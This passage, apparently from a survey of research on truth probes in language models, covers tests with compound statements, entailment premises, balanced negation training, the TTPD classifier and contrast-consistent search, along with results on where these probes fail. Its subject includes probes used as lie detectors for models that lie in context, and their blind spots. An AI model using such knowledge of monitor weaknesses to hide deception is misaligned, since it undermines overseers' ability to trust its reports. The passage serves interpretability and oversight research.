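They drew the two parts independently, so knowing whether one is true doesn't help predict whether the other is. A simpler way to balance the labels would be to give half of the conjunctions two true parts and divide the rest evenly among the three false combinations. But the parts would then be correlated, and a probe that read only one of them would be 83% accurate, compared with 79% under independent sampling.

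Both parts are true in about 8.6% of the disjunctions, or 17% of those labelled true. In ordinary English, "either A or B" can mean "one but not both", so a model could reasonably treat these statements as false.

### What a shortcut can achieve

Suppose a probe reads only the second part of a conjunction. This is a realistic worry, because the full stop where most probes read comes straight after that part. The probe is right whenever the second part is false, since the whole conjunction is then false too, and whenever both parts are true. With independent sampling at 1/√2, its accuracy is

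(1 − 1/√2) + 1/2 ≈ 0.79.

If each part were true half the time, the figure would be 1/2 + 1/4 = 75%, which is no better than calling everything false.

A probe that adds up the associations in both parts does much better. Suppose it scores each part +1 if that part names a city with its own country and −1 if it doesn't. True conjunctions then total 2, and false ones total 0 or −2. True disjunctions total 2 or 0, and false ones total −2. Within each dataset, every true statement scores above every false one, so the AUROC is 1.

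Testing conjunctions and disjunctions together doesn't solve the problem. When exactly one part is true, the total is 0 for both a false conjunction and a true disjunction, so the total's AUROC drops to about 0.91. But a linear probe could also detect the word "or". If it adds 1 to the total for a disjunction and subtracts 1 for a conjunction, the result is positive exactly when the statement is true.

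A probe could also respond to any mismatched pair of names. This would separate true conjunctions from false ones perfectly, but most true disjunctions contain one false part, so the probe would score them as low as false disjunctions. The table gives the AUROC of each shortcut on datasets balanced the way Marks and Tegmark balance theirs.

| What the probe reads | Conjunctions | Disjunctions |
|---|---|---|
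| Association in the second part only | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Sum of the associations in both parts | 1 | 1 |
| Whether any part lacks association | 1 | 0.59 |

### Compounds that defeat the sum

Small changes to the compounds make them a real test of association. One change is to negate a part, as in "It is the case both that Paris is in France and that Rome is not in Spain". Another is to say that exactly one of two statements is true, so that the compound's truth value is the XOR of theirs.

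| Compound | AUROC of the summed associations |
|---|---|
| Both A and B | 1 |
| Both A and not B | 0.5 |
| Both not A and not B | 0 |
| Exactly one of A and B | 0.5 |

These figures assume balanced labels, which for the last row means each part is true half the time. "Exactly one" is the most demanding case because no weighted sum of the two associations does better than chance. A conjunction with one negated part is less demanding, since a probe that reads only the second part scores 0.79 when the negation is in the first. The same probe scores 0.21 when the negation is in the second part, so the dataset should include equal numbers of both.

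AUROC is a safer measure than accuracy for the "exactly one" statements. The sum is 0 for all the true ones and either 2 or −2 for the false ones. A threshold just below 0 would classify all the true statements and half of the false ones correctly. Accuracy would then be 75%, even though the sum ranks true statements above false ones only half the time, which is an AUROC of 0.5.

If a probe passed the conjunction, disjunction and entailment tests, that would rule out the possibility that it tracks only a simple sum of associations. It could still be tracking a feature other than truth, such as whether a statement is commonly believed, because such features respond to logical operations much as truth does.

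### From single statements to compounds

Bao and colleagues trained their four kinds of probe on the affirmative and negated statements from all six topics, then tested them on conjunctions and disjunctions of the affirmative ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, every probe had an AUROC above 0.5 for both conjunctions and disjunctions on every topic. The same was true of the Mistral-7B probes. Among the Llama models, probes performed better on those with greater general capability.

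The training data included negated statements, so a probe that relied on association alone would have fitted it badly. The experiment therefore tests whether a direction that already works for negation also works for longer statements.

The lenient threshold of 0.5 is too low to settle that question, since a probe that used only the second part of each balanced compound would have an AUROC of 0.79. The compounds also reuse facts from the training data, so probes could have scored higher by memorising those facts.

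The difference between conjunctions and disjunctions is more informative. The probes did noticeably worse on disjunctions for animal classes, chemical symbols and Spanish translations. Bao and colleagues suggest that Llama-3.1-8B is worse at interpreting the truth of disjunctions. Wording is unlikely to be the reason, because they had already rewritten Bürger and colleagues' disjunctions to match the conjunctions. The originals used a pronoun in place of the subject in the second half of each disjunction.

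Another possibility is that the probes partly detect whether a statement contains anything false. A probe that detected only this would rank conjunctions perfectly and do little better than chance on disjunctions, as the table of shortcuts shows. Researchers could check this by splitting the true disjunctions by how many of their parts are true. If those with one true part scored nearly as low as false disjunctions, the probe would be responding to the false part rather than to whether the whole statement is true.

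Marks and Tegmark found that true and false conjunctions separate at later layers of LLaMA-2-13B than true and false simple statements do. A layer that suits simple statements may therefore be too early for compound statements.

### Counting cities

Poulis and colleagues went beyond conjunction to statements about how many cities on a list are in a given country. They used the same knowledge of city locations in every task so that only what the model has to do with the facts would vary. The AUROCs below are approximate and come from probes trained and tested on the same task in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

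| Task | Example | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction (F2) | Both "Paris is in France" and "Dortmund is in Germany" | 1.0 |
| Counting over two cities (F3) | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | 1.0 |
| Counting over five cities (F4) | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund | 0.8 |

In another task, F5, the statements make claims about two countries at once over a list of six cities. When Poulis and colleagues plotted the layer 25 activations for these statements along the probe's direction, the true and false ones were almost indistinguishable.

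The two-city task doesn't require counting, because "exactly 2" of two cities are in France when both are, so the statement is a conjunction in different words. Poulis and colleagues included it to test whether models use this shortcut. The probes reached near-perfect scores at about the same depth as for conjunctions, while the five- and six-city tasks became separable only in later layers, which suggests the model uses it. The sum of the associations would also rank these statements perfectly. Changing the 2 to a 1 would turn the task into the "exactly one" test without lengthening the sentences.

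The five-city task is closer to a test that a probe can't pass by tracking association alone. The stated number varies, and a statement is true only if that number matches how many of the cities actually belong to the country. If the actual count has the same distribution in true and false statements, a probe that reads only the count will score at chance.

At layer 25, a probe trained on the two-city task had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city task, compared with 0.82 for one trained on the five-city task itself. So the activations contained information about whether the stated number was right, but the direction learned from the two-city task missed most of it. Probes trained on simple affirmative statements didn't transfer to the five- and six-city tasks either. According to the paper's main text, they did transfer to the two-city task, but according to its appendix, they didn't.

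To find where the difficulty begins, Poulis and colleagues also trained probes on lists of three and four cities. Performance dropped as soon as the list had three cities and hardly changed after that. This suggests that counting is the cause, because if sentence length were the cause, adding a fourth or fifth city should have lowered performance about as much as adding the third.

The transfer was probably poor because the model represents the correctness of a count weakly or in a different direction. It is less likely that the probe trained on simple affirmative statements was tracking association, since at this layer it also worked on negated ones. The probe's direction accounted for 29% of the variance in the activations for conjunctions and 17% for simple affirmative statements, but only about 3% for the two-city task and 1% for the five- and six-city ones. The same limit appeared in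 all four models tested.

### Can a network learn the operators?

The compounds that expose association are also harder for the model to process, and any truth probe will fail on them if the model can't combine negation with "or". In *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025) studied how well networks learn such combinations when trained only on logic. They trained small transformers, with about 1.8 million parameters, to read a formula such as "a and not b" and assign its variables truth values that make it true. The formulas used up to five variables and the operators "not", "and", "or", XOR and "if and only if".

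The transformers and two other kinds of network all solved at least 87% of new formulas. That is less impressive than it looks, since on average half of all complete assignments satisfy a formula in the validation data. Langedijk and colleagues then removed certain combinations from training, for example every formula in which "not" applies to an "or". The networks usually handled the unseen combinations, except when these involved negation. A standard transformer that had never seen a particular operator negated failed on even the simplest formulas of that kind. Building the formula's structure into the network helped in two cases out of three, but performance on the unseen negations still lagged well behind.

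These networks are tiny and were trained only on logic, so the result may not carry over to language models, whose training text includes many negated sentences of all kinds. But it shows that a network can learn to negate one kind of expression without learning to negate another. A model that handles "Paris is not in Japan" may therefore still fail on "It is not the case that either A or B", so its answers on negated compounds need to be checked separately.

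### Premises and hypotheses

Entailment relates separate sentences. A premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is. Denying the premise removes its support for the hypothesis, so a probe's score for the hypothesis should depend on whether the text affirms or denies the premise. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested this on LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and on two versions of OLMo-7B.

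The sentences come from two collections, SNLI and EntailmentBank. In SNLI, the premise describes a picture that the model can't see ("Four children are playing in some water"), and the hypothesis either follows from it ("The children are wet") or contradicts it. In EntailmentBank, the premises are school science facts and the hypothesis is an answer to a multiple-choice question. Wrong answers serve as the contradicted hypotheses. The prompt labels each premise "correct" or "incorrect", so changing that one word is enough to negate the premise.

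Schouten and colleagues trained some probes on hypotheses alone and others on hypotheses preceded by affirmed premises. They then measured the premise effect, how far an affirmed premise moves the probe's score for the hypothesis. They express their four error scores as multiples of this effect. The table gives the scores for logistic regression probes on EntailmentBank in LLaMA-2-7B, at the layer where each probe was most accurate.

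| Error | Change to the premise | What a consistent probe should do | Trained without premises | Trained with premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Random letters replace its text | Ignore it | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| E2 | An unrelated premise replaces it | Ignore it | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| E3 | The prompt labels it "incorrect" | Not move the same way as for "correct" | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| E4 | The prompt labels it "incorrect" | Give the same score as for "correct" | 1.36 | 1.16 |

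A probe that responds to premises cannot score 0 on both E3 and E4, because the two assume different ways of using a premise. E3 assumes that the model follows the label in the text, so it counts any support that a premise labelled "incorrect" gives to an entailed hypothesis. E4 measures how much the label changes the hypothesis's score, which should be zero if the model relies only on what it learned in training about the premise. Suppose a hypothesis scores 0.5 alone, 0.8 after an affirmed premise and 0.6 after a denied one. The premise effect is 0.3, so E3 is 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33, and E4 is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67.

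Relevant premises did shift the probes' scores the right way. For the probe trained without premises, affirmed premises raised the average score of entailed hypotheses from 0.50 to 0.78 and lowered that of contradicted ones to 0.24. Its accuracy was 93%, compared with 80% for the model's own choice between "correct" and "incorrect". So the direction it learned was not limited to facts stored in the model.

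However, an E1 near 1 means that a string of random letters moved the score about as far as the real premise did. This may be because the sentence containing the random letters still ended with "is correct", and the word "correct" alone may have affected the hypothesis. Training with premises roughly halved this error. A larger model didn't reliably reduce it, and E1 was 1.80 for the corresponding probe trained without premises in LLaMA-2-13B.

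The SNLI results look more like the confound that negation exposes in single statements. A logistic regression probe trained without premises gave entailed hypotheses an average score of 0.67 after a premise labelled "correct" and 0.75 after the same premise labelled "incorrect". Denying that the children were playing in water raised the probe's score for the claim that they were wet. The model has no access to the picture the premise describes, so it has no independent knowledge that would justify ignoring the label. Schouten and colleagues attribute part of the problem to wording in SNLI's hypotheses that gives away the answer without the premise.

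After training with premises, the probe scored entailed hypotheses higher when the premise was affirmed (0.93) than when it was denied (0.77). But these hypotheses scored only 0.51 without a premise, so a denied premise still raised the score about 60% as much as an affirmed one. Some of this increase may be reasonable. "Four children are playing in some water" could be incorrect because there are only three children, who would still be wet. But a probe that responded to the shared subject matter of the premise and hypothesis, regardless of the premise's label, would produce the same pattern.

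Instruction tuning changed the balance between E3 and E4. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the probes' scores depended much more on whether the prompt affirmed or denied the premise in the instruction-tuned version than in the base version. Schouten and colleagues take this as a sign that instruction tuning makes a model more inclined to treat earlier assertions as true.

Adding context also changes the truth direction, which may help explain why training with premises matters so much. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared truth directions with and without context in four models. The two directions were roughly perpendicular in early layers and converged in the middle ones. Context generally pushed true and false statements further apart, and context that contradicted knowledge stored in the model caused larger changes than context that agreed with it.

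Finally, Schouten and colleagues tested whether the model uses these directions when it draws inferences. In layers 8 to 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, they shifted the activations of affirmed premises towards "false", at the word "correct" and the full stop after it, and measured the hypothesis along the same direction. Entailed hypotheses became less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, and contradicted ones became more probable. A shift that merely carried over from the premise to the hypothesis would have moved both kinds the same way.

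In the same model, changing the premise's label from "correct" to "incorrect" lowered the average score of entailed hypotheses by about 27 points for the kinds of probe whose directions worked best in this experiment. The shift along these directions reproduced only a little over a third of that drop, which suggests that the model also carries information about the premise's truth in other directions or at other tokens. The logistic regression direction had a smaller effect than the others, even though logistic regression probes were among the most accurate classifiers.

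## Does training on negated statements repair the probe?

Training the probe on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements removes the main cause of inversion, provided the model represents the truth of both kinds along a common direction. The probe usually becomes a better classifier, but it is harder to predict whether its direction will also have more influence on the model's answers.

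### Why balance removes association

In a balanced training set, association does not predict truth, because half of the statements that pair Paris with France are true and half are false.

The two-direction formula shows the effect on a probe that uses the difference between the average activations of true and false statements. Let q be the share of training statements that are affirmative, and suppose half of each kind are true. The difference is then

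2t_G + 2(2q − 1) t_P.

If the training set contains only affirmative statements, q is 1 and the probe points along t_A. If it contains equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, q is 1/2 and t_P cancels out of the probe's direction.

Adding a few negated statements to the training data is not enough to repair the probe. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, the probe still inverts on negated statements whenever (2q − 1)|t_P|² > |t_G|². In Qwen2.5-1.5B, where Vicidomini's figures imply that |t_P|² is about 2.4 times |t_G|², negated statements would have to make up at least 29% of the training data to prevent this. They made up about 3% in Levinstein and Herrmann's second round of training, although the formula applies only loosely there because that probe was a neural network.

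Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements removes t_P from the probe, but it cannot create a t_G that the model lacks. Linear probes for RoBERTa stayed below 70% accuracy even with this balance.

### Adding the opposite statements

Marks and Tegmark tested the effect of balanced training data by training probes on cities with and without neg_cities, and on larger_than with and without smaller_than. They measured accuracy on their other datasets, which included translations, compound statements and three collections from earlier work with more varied statements. In both cases, adding the second dataset raised average accuracy.

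Adding neg_cities to the training data improved the probe mostly on neg_sp_en_trans, the negated translations. We would expect this if balancing the data had stopped the probe from tracking association. But both datasets contain the word "not", so the probe might have learned something specific to that word.

The number comparisons are informative because neither dataset contains "not". Training on both stops the probe from relying on whether the first number is larger, much as adding negated cities stops it from relying on association. The resulting probes also did better on datasets with quite different subjects and sentence structures, and they can't have done so by learning how "not" works.

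Garg compares some of these results with those of a classifier that uses only the words of each statement. The probes in the table are difference-in-means probes.

| Training data | Test data | Words only | LLaMA-2-13B probe | LLaMA-2-70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| larger_than | smaller_than | 0% | 7% | 55% |
| larger_than and smaller_than | sp_en_trans | 49% | 97% | 97% |

The words-only classifier got every statement in smaller_than wrong because the same pairs of numbers appear in both datasets with opposite labels. The LLaMA-2-13B probe did almost as badly, so a nearly complete inversion can occur without any negation word. The words-only classifier was at chance on the translations, so the probes' 97% accuracy there must depend on something the models had learned.

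That 97% is still not proof that the probes track truth. The translations in sp_en_trans are all affirmative, and the true ones are nearly always more probable text than the false ones. If the probes learned a direction for plausible text from the number comparisons, they could do well on the translations without tracking truth.

### Does the direction change the model's answers?

A direction can separate true statements from false ones without affecting the model's output. To test for an effect, Marks and Tegmark added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements and checked whether the model then labelled them true.

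Marks and Tegmark expected the training method to matter here. Suppose truth shifts an activation by (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and an unrelated feature shifts it by large amounts along (1, 1). The direction (1, −1) classifies perfectly because the unrelated feature cancels out of the score, so logistic regression will tend towards it. But adding (1, −1) to an activation also changes its second coordinate, which has nothing to do with truth. The difference between the two class averages is (2, 0), which points along the truth direction because the unrelated feature averages out. They call a probe that uses this difference a mass-mean probe.

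Their prompt contained two Spanish translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for the model to label. They made the change at the end of the third statement, in the layers where they had found a large effect in their earlier copying experiments. They scaled each direction so that adding it to the average false training statement would give the same probe output as the average true one. For a difference-in-means probe, the added vector is therefore the difference between the two averages.

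Let D be the model's probability of "TRUE" minus its probability of "FALSE", averaged over many translations. The effect is

(D for shifted false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

If D is 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the shift raises the false ones to 0.5, the effect is 1.1/1.4, or about 0.79. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means full acceptance of the false translations.

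| Training data | 13B, difference in means | 13B, logistic regression | 70B, difference in means | 70B, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities | .77 | .13 | .58 | .55 |
| cities and neg_cities | .85 | .33 | .81 | .61 |
| larger_than | .71 | .28 | .67 | .61 |
| larger_than and smaller_than | .26 | .07 | .66 | .54 |

Adding the negated cities increased the effect for both methods in both models. Adding the opposite comparison reduced it in LLaMA-2-13B, from .71 to .26 for the difference in means. In the reverse experiment, which subtracts the direction from true statements to make the model reject them, the effect in LLaMA-2-13B rose from .90 to .97 with the negated cities and fell from .79 to .53 with the opposite comparison.

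The fall is surprising because the same change in training data had made the probes more accurate on these translations. Marks and Tegmark leave it unexplained. The vector's length may be part of the reason. When two datasets are the same size, the difference in means for the pooled data is the average of the two separate differences. In LLaMA-2-13B, the differences for larger_than and smaller_than point in nearly opposite directions, so averaging them cancels most of their length. Classification depends only on the vector's direction, so shortening the vector need not make it less accurate, but adding a shorter vector moves the activations less. In LLaMA-2-70B, true and false comparisons separate in a common direction, so less should cancel, and the effect hardly changed.

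This can't be the full explanation. The larger_than vector is the pooled vector plus the part that pooling cancels. If their effects are roughly additive, most of the .71 came from the cancelled part, which points towards true statements in one dataset and towards false ones in the other. It is unclear why such a vector would make a model accept wrong Spanish translations.

So adding smaller_than improved the probe's accuracy but weakened the direction's influence on LLaMA-2-13B's answers. Accuracy on varied data matters more for screening statements. A claim that the model uses the direction to judge truth also needs an intervention, and even a large effect wouldn't prove it, because the direction from the likely dataset had an effect of .70.

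### A classifier built from two directions

Bürger and colleagues designed a classifier called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction) around the geometry of affirmative and negated statements.

1. Collect activations for affirmative and negated statements on several topics, with true and false statements of each kind.
2. Subtract each topic's average activation and estimate t_G by least squares. The same fit yields t_P, but the classifier doesn't use it.
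3. Train a logistic regression to tell affirmative statements from negated ones. Its weights give a polarity direction.
4. Reduce every activation to two numbers, its projections on t_G and on the polarity direction.
5. Train a second logistic regression to predict truth from those two numbers.

The polarity direction in step 3 marks the presence of "not", so it is close to the vector d and not to t_P. It is there to correct the threshold for any uniform shift that negation causes in the scores along t_G. Write x for the projection on t_G and y for the projection on the polarity direction. The final classifier is

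p(true) = σ(ax + by + c),

and the term by raises or lowers the score according to the statement's polarity. This last step fits only three numbers, whereas an ordinary linear probe for LLaMA3-8B fits 4,096 weights.

The final paper reports 94% accuracy both for distinguishing true from false factual statements and for detecting lies in more realistic situations. The second figure comes from 52 scenarios in which the model receives context and then answers truthfully or lies. Bürger and colleagues' conference slides give 93.8 ± 1.5% for these scenarios, compared with 79 ± 8% for logistic regression and 73 ± 12% for CCS, a method that learns from contrast pairs without labels. An earlier abstract, still on the conference's page for the paper, gives 95% for simple statements and 82% for the realistic lies.

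Balanced data alone can't explain TTPD's lead over CCS, because CCS also trains on statements and their negations. Using only two directions probably helps too, since it makes the classifier less likely to fit chance patterns in the training set. But 94% accuracy on 52 scenarios means about three errors, so the test provides little evidence about rarer kinds of failure.

Later work found that balancing affirmative and negated statements doesn't remove all of a probe's limits. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens used the same statements for their linear probes, which transferred well between short conversations that end in a lie but poorly to longer ones in which the lie comes earlier. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, built three datasets with nearly equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements and tested 16 models. They concluded that common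 probes don't provide a reliable, transferable direction and that in some settings they do worse than asking the model.

Some of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's statements are about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A model has no grounds for treating this sentence or its negation as true. A probe with only two labels has to choose one anyway, and a difference-in-means probe often did so with high confidence. Negation should swap true and false but leave "neither" unchanged, and a probe can't learn that third case from a training set without "neither" statements.

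### What to hold out instead

If a probe was trained on statements with "not", a good score on new statements with "not" shows only that it works on data like its training data. It could have learned a feature specific to that word or to the sentence template. Researchers who use a transformation in training therefore need a different one as a control, even if the test statements use different facts.

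With the number comparisons, a simple design is to train a probe on one way of reversing truth and test it on another. The larger_than and smaller_than statements don't contain "not", so neg_cities is still an independent test for a probe trained on them. For a probe trained on cities and neg_cities, the number comparisons can serve as the control. Marks and Tegmark tested every probe on all their true/false datasets, so their experiments covered both arrangements.

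A test can also use opposites, such as "outside" for "in", and keep the subject the same. "Paris is outside Japan" is true and "Paris is outside France" is false, and neither contains a negation word. If a probe trained on statements with "not" scores the false statement higher in such pairs, it has probably learned an exception for "not" and still relies on word association in other statements.

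Other wordings, such as "It is not the case that Paris is in France" or, for facts about habits or events, "never", test whether the probe depends on the exact form of the negation. Double negation is a harder test. "It is not the case that Paris is not in France" is true, but a probe that relies on association and reverses it once whenever a negation is present will classify it as false. Marks and Tegmark's collection of common claims contains some negations that sound more natural, such as "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", but mixes them with many other kinds of sentence, so an average over the collection doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

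Researchers have used compounds more often as held-out tests. Bürger and colleagues' data include conjunctions and disjunctions, and *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports 500 conjunctions for each topic. Bao and colleagues used compounds to test probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements. They also tested multiple-choice and short-answer questions, and Poulis and colleagues describe transfer to these as weaker than transfer to logical transformations. A probe that sums associations fails on compounds with a negated part, but these compounds contain "not", so they are not fully independent of the training data. A compound such as "Exactly one of these statements is true" avoids this overlap because it contains no negation.

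Translating a statement changes its words but keeps the facts the same. Nguyen and colleagues tested an English negation direction in other languages, and it worked most reliably in three of their six models. Since those three models represent negation similarly across languages, a truth probe that worked in English but failed on French negations would probably depend on something specific to English. Success on the French negations would be weaker evidence, because the probe could rely on the shared representation of negation without having learned anything about other ways of reversing truth.

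Researchers can eventually add all of these to the training data, and they have some reason to. Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained probes on more than 40 datasets and found that the variety of the data helped more than its volume. But a transformation used in training can no longer serve as a control, so researchers have to keep at least one kind out of training, and out of the choice of layer and threshold, until the final test.

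## Can negation train a probe without labels?

A sentence and its negation have opposite truth values, even when nobody knows which is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used this fact to train truth probes without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. This requirement rules out association, because a sentence and its negation name the same things. But many features other than truth also meet it, and CCS probes have often found one of those instead.

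Burns and colleagues wanted to avoid labels because people can't always supply correct ones. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat human errors, and a model trained to get high ratings from people may make errors the raters can't detect. A probe trained on labels from the same people could learn those errors too.

### How CCS works

The training data are contrast pairs. Burns and colleagues made some by answering yes-or-no questions both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". For film reviews, one version ended in "positive" and the other in "negative". A plain sentence and its negation also form a contrast pair.

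The two versions in a pair differ in wording as well as in truth, and a probe could easily use the wording to tell them apart. CCS therefore normalises the activations first. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from each "No" activation, so both groups have an average of zero.

A linear probe converts each normalised activation into a number between 0 and 1. Write p⁺ for its output on the first member of a pair and p⁻ for its output on the second. Training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

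consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²,

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The consistency loss is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 for every statement, so the confidence loss penalises pairs in which neither output is close to 0. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, have a consistency loss of 0.01 and a confidence loss of 0.04.

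To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and compares the result with 0.5. The losses don't determine whether a high average means "true" or "false", so Burns and colleagues scored both interpretations on the test set and kept the more accurate one. Accuracy then can't fall below 50%, and a probe that got every answer backwards would score 100%. To run a negation control on such a probe, researchers have to choose the interpretation beforehand, using other data.

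### Several probes with zero loss

For the pair "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", a perfect truth probe outputs 1 and 0, so its loss is [1 − (1 − 0)]² + min(1, 0)² = 0. A probe that detects the word "not" outputs 0 and 1, so its loss is also [0 − (1 − 1)]² + min(0, 1)² = 0. The table adds the corresponding pair about Japan and two more probes.

| Probe | France: p⁺, p⁻ | Japan: p⁺, p⁻ | Average loss |
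|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Contains "not" | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Association | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1.5 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 |

On clear statements, a probe that tracks truth must be consistent under negation. If a probe gives high scores to both "Paris is in France" and its negation, it isn't tracking truth, and no labels are needed to tell. But consistency isn't sufficient, since a detector for the word "not" would also be perfectly consistent, as would a probe for what most people believe. Neither of the CCS losses is specific to truth, and researchers have since adapted the method to other concepts with opposites, such as harmful and harmless content.

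The statements have to be clearly true or false because the confidence loss pushes the probe to score one member of every pair as false. For a sentence about an invented city, it would be sensible to give both members 0.5, but that output has a loss of 0.25. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) mixed solutions to maths problems with political value judgements that have no agreed answer. They ran CCS and several other methods on Llama-3.1-70B, none of them trained on labels for this task. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and middling ones to the politics. For every method, the maths accounted for less than 60% of the variation in the scores, compared with the 50% expected if a method scored both kinds identically.

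### What normalisation should leave

On the two-direction account, CCS ought to work for plain sentences. Let τ be +1 if the affirmative member of a pair is true and −1 if it is false. When half the affirmative sentences are true, normalisation removes the polarity direction d and leaves

affirmative member: τ t_G + τ t_P,

negated member: −τ t_G + τ t_P.

For a linear probe without a constant term, the outputs for a statement and its negation add up to 1 only if their scores are exact opposites, which requires w · t_P = 0. Confident outputs also require w · t_G to be far from zero, so the probe should track t_G or its reverse. Balanced labelled data have the same effect on a difference-in-means probe.

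The argument depends on the training set having a balance of true and false sentences. If every affirmative sentence were true, their average would contain t_G, and normalisation would remove truth along with the wording. Consistent with this, Canavan and colleagues found that CCS got much worse when every maths solution in the training set was correct. But when every solution was incorrect, CCS did as well as with balanced data, or better, which this reasoning can't explain.

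In its first tests, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets and five models, all of them now old. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for favouring one answer, and logistic regression with labels averaged 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

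However, a much simpler method did almost as well, reaching 70.1% without either loss. Burns and colleagues subtracted one member of each normalised pair from the other and took the direction in which these differences varied most. The formulas above suggest that this works because t_P cancels in the subtraction, leaving 2τ t_G. Most of the benefit seems to come from the pairing and the normalisation.

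### Plain sentences and their negations

Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on LLaMA 30B with simple statements about science or companies and their negations, the kind of pair that best fits the method's rationale. The probes reached a very low loss but only 50% to 57% accuracy.

| Layer | CCS loss | Average output, affirmative | Average output, negated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | .009 | .968 | .035 | 55.2% |
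| 56 | .003 | .990 | .012 | 56.8% |
| 52 | .013 | .389 | .601 | 50.2% |

About half the sentences of each kind were true, so a truth probe would have averaged about 0.5 on both. In layers 60 and 56, the probes were plainly detecting negation. In layer 52, the confidence loss was only 0.002, so at least one output in a typical pair must have been close to 0. That probe was tracking some other feature that divides the pairs but is unrelated to truth.

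Normalisation was meant to prevent the first kind of failure, and for a linear probe it very nearly does. Once both groups have a mean of zero, any linear score has the same mean in both. The probe's outputs could then average .968 in one group and .035 in the other only if a few extreme scores offset all the rest.

But the probes behind these figures were nonlinear, with a hidden layer of 100 units, and such a network can detect negation even when the affirmative and negated sentences have equal averages. With t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 1.5), as in the earlier example, the normalised affirmative sentences lie at (1, 1.5) and (−1, −1.5), and the negated ones at (−1, 1.5) and (1, −1.5). Both groups have an average of zero and the same spread along each axis, but a network can learn to separate them because the product of the two coordinates is positive for every affirmative sentence and negative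 for every negated one.

This may not be the whole explanation. Levinstein and Herrmann tried various methods and settings and got similar results. Their supervised probes had also done poorly on negated statements at these layers, even when trained on some labelled negations, so these layers may have contained little of t_G for CCS to find.

### Any feature can satisfy the condition

The "not" detector is one case of a general result. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that for any yes-or-no feature of the questions, however irrelevant, there is a probe with zero CCS loss whose answer to each question is the value of that feature.

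The proof constructs the probe. Let h be the feature, equal to 0 or 1 for each question, and let s be the position in the pair, 0 for the first member and 1 for the second. The probe outputs h XOR s, which is h for the first member and 1 − h for the second. The losses are

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0 and min(h, 1 − h)² = 0,

and the averaged answer is h. If h is "the city's name begins with P", the probe outputs 1 and 0 for every pair about Paris and 0 and 1 for every pair about Berlin. The truth probe in the table above has the same form, with "Paris is in this country" as h. In the "not" detector, h is 0 for every question.

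A second theorem, which covers imperfect probes, shows that any probe can be altered to match any other way of answering the questions without changing its loss, if the loss is symmetric. The alteration replaces both of the probe's outputs with one minus themselves wherever the two disagree, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency loss is 0.01 before and after. The original confidence loss would fall from 0.04 to 0.01, because it rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues regard that as an unintended bias and use a symmetric version, the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.01 in both cases.

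Both theorems are about which probes exist. A linear probe can compute h XOR s only if the activations contain a suitable direction, and training still has to find that direction. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and ran experiments to see which probes CCS finds in practice.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

In the first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative". They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the others. CCS classified the reviews well without the extra words, but its accuracy fell to about 50% when they were added. Many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting values, separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly. Logistic regression with labels still worked, so the activations contained the sentiment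 of the review.

A CCS probe can end up tracking "banana" even though the word appears in both members of a pair. A direction for "banana" alone would give both members the same score, just as association does. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain how this happens in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. Suppose that along some direction the "positive" version lies 5 units above the "negative" version in banana prompts but only 3 units above it in shed prompts. Normalisation subtracts the average difference of 4, which leaves +1 for banana and −1 for shed. The remainder has opposite signs in the two members of each pair, as the consistency loss requires, and it separates banana prompts from shed prompts.

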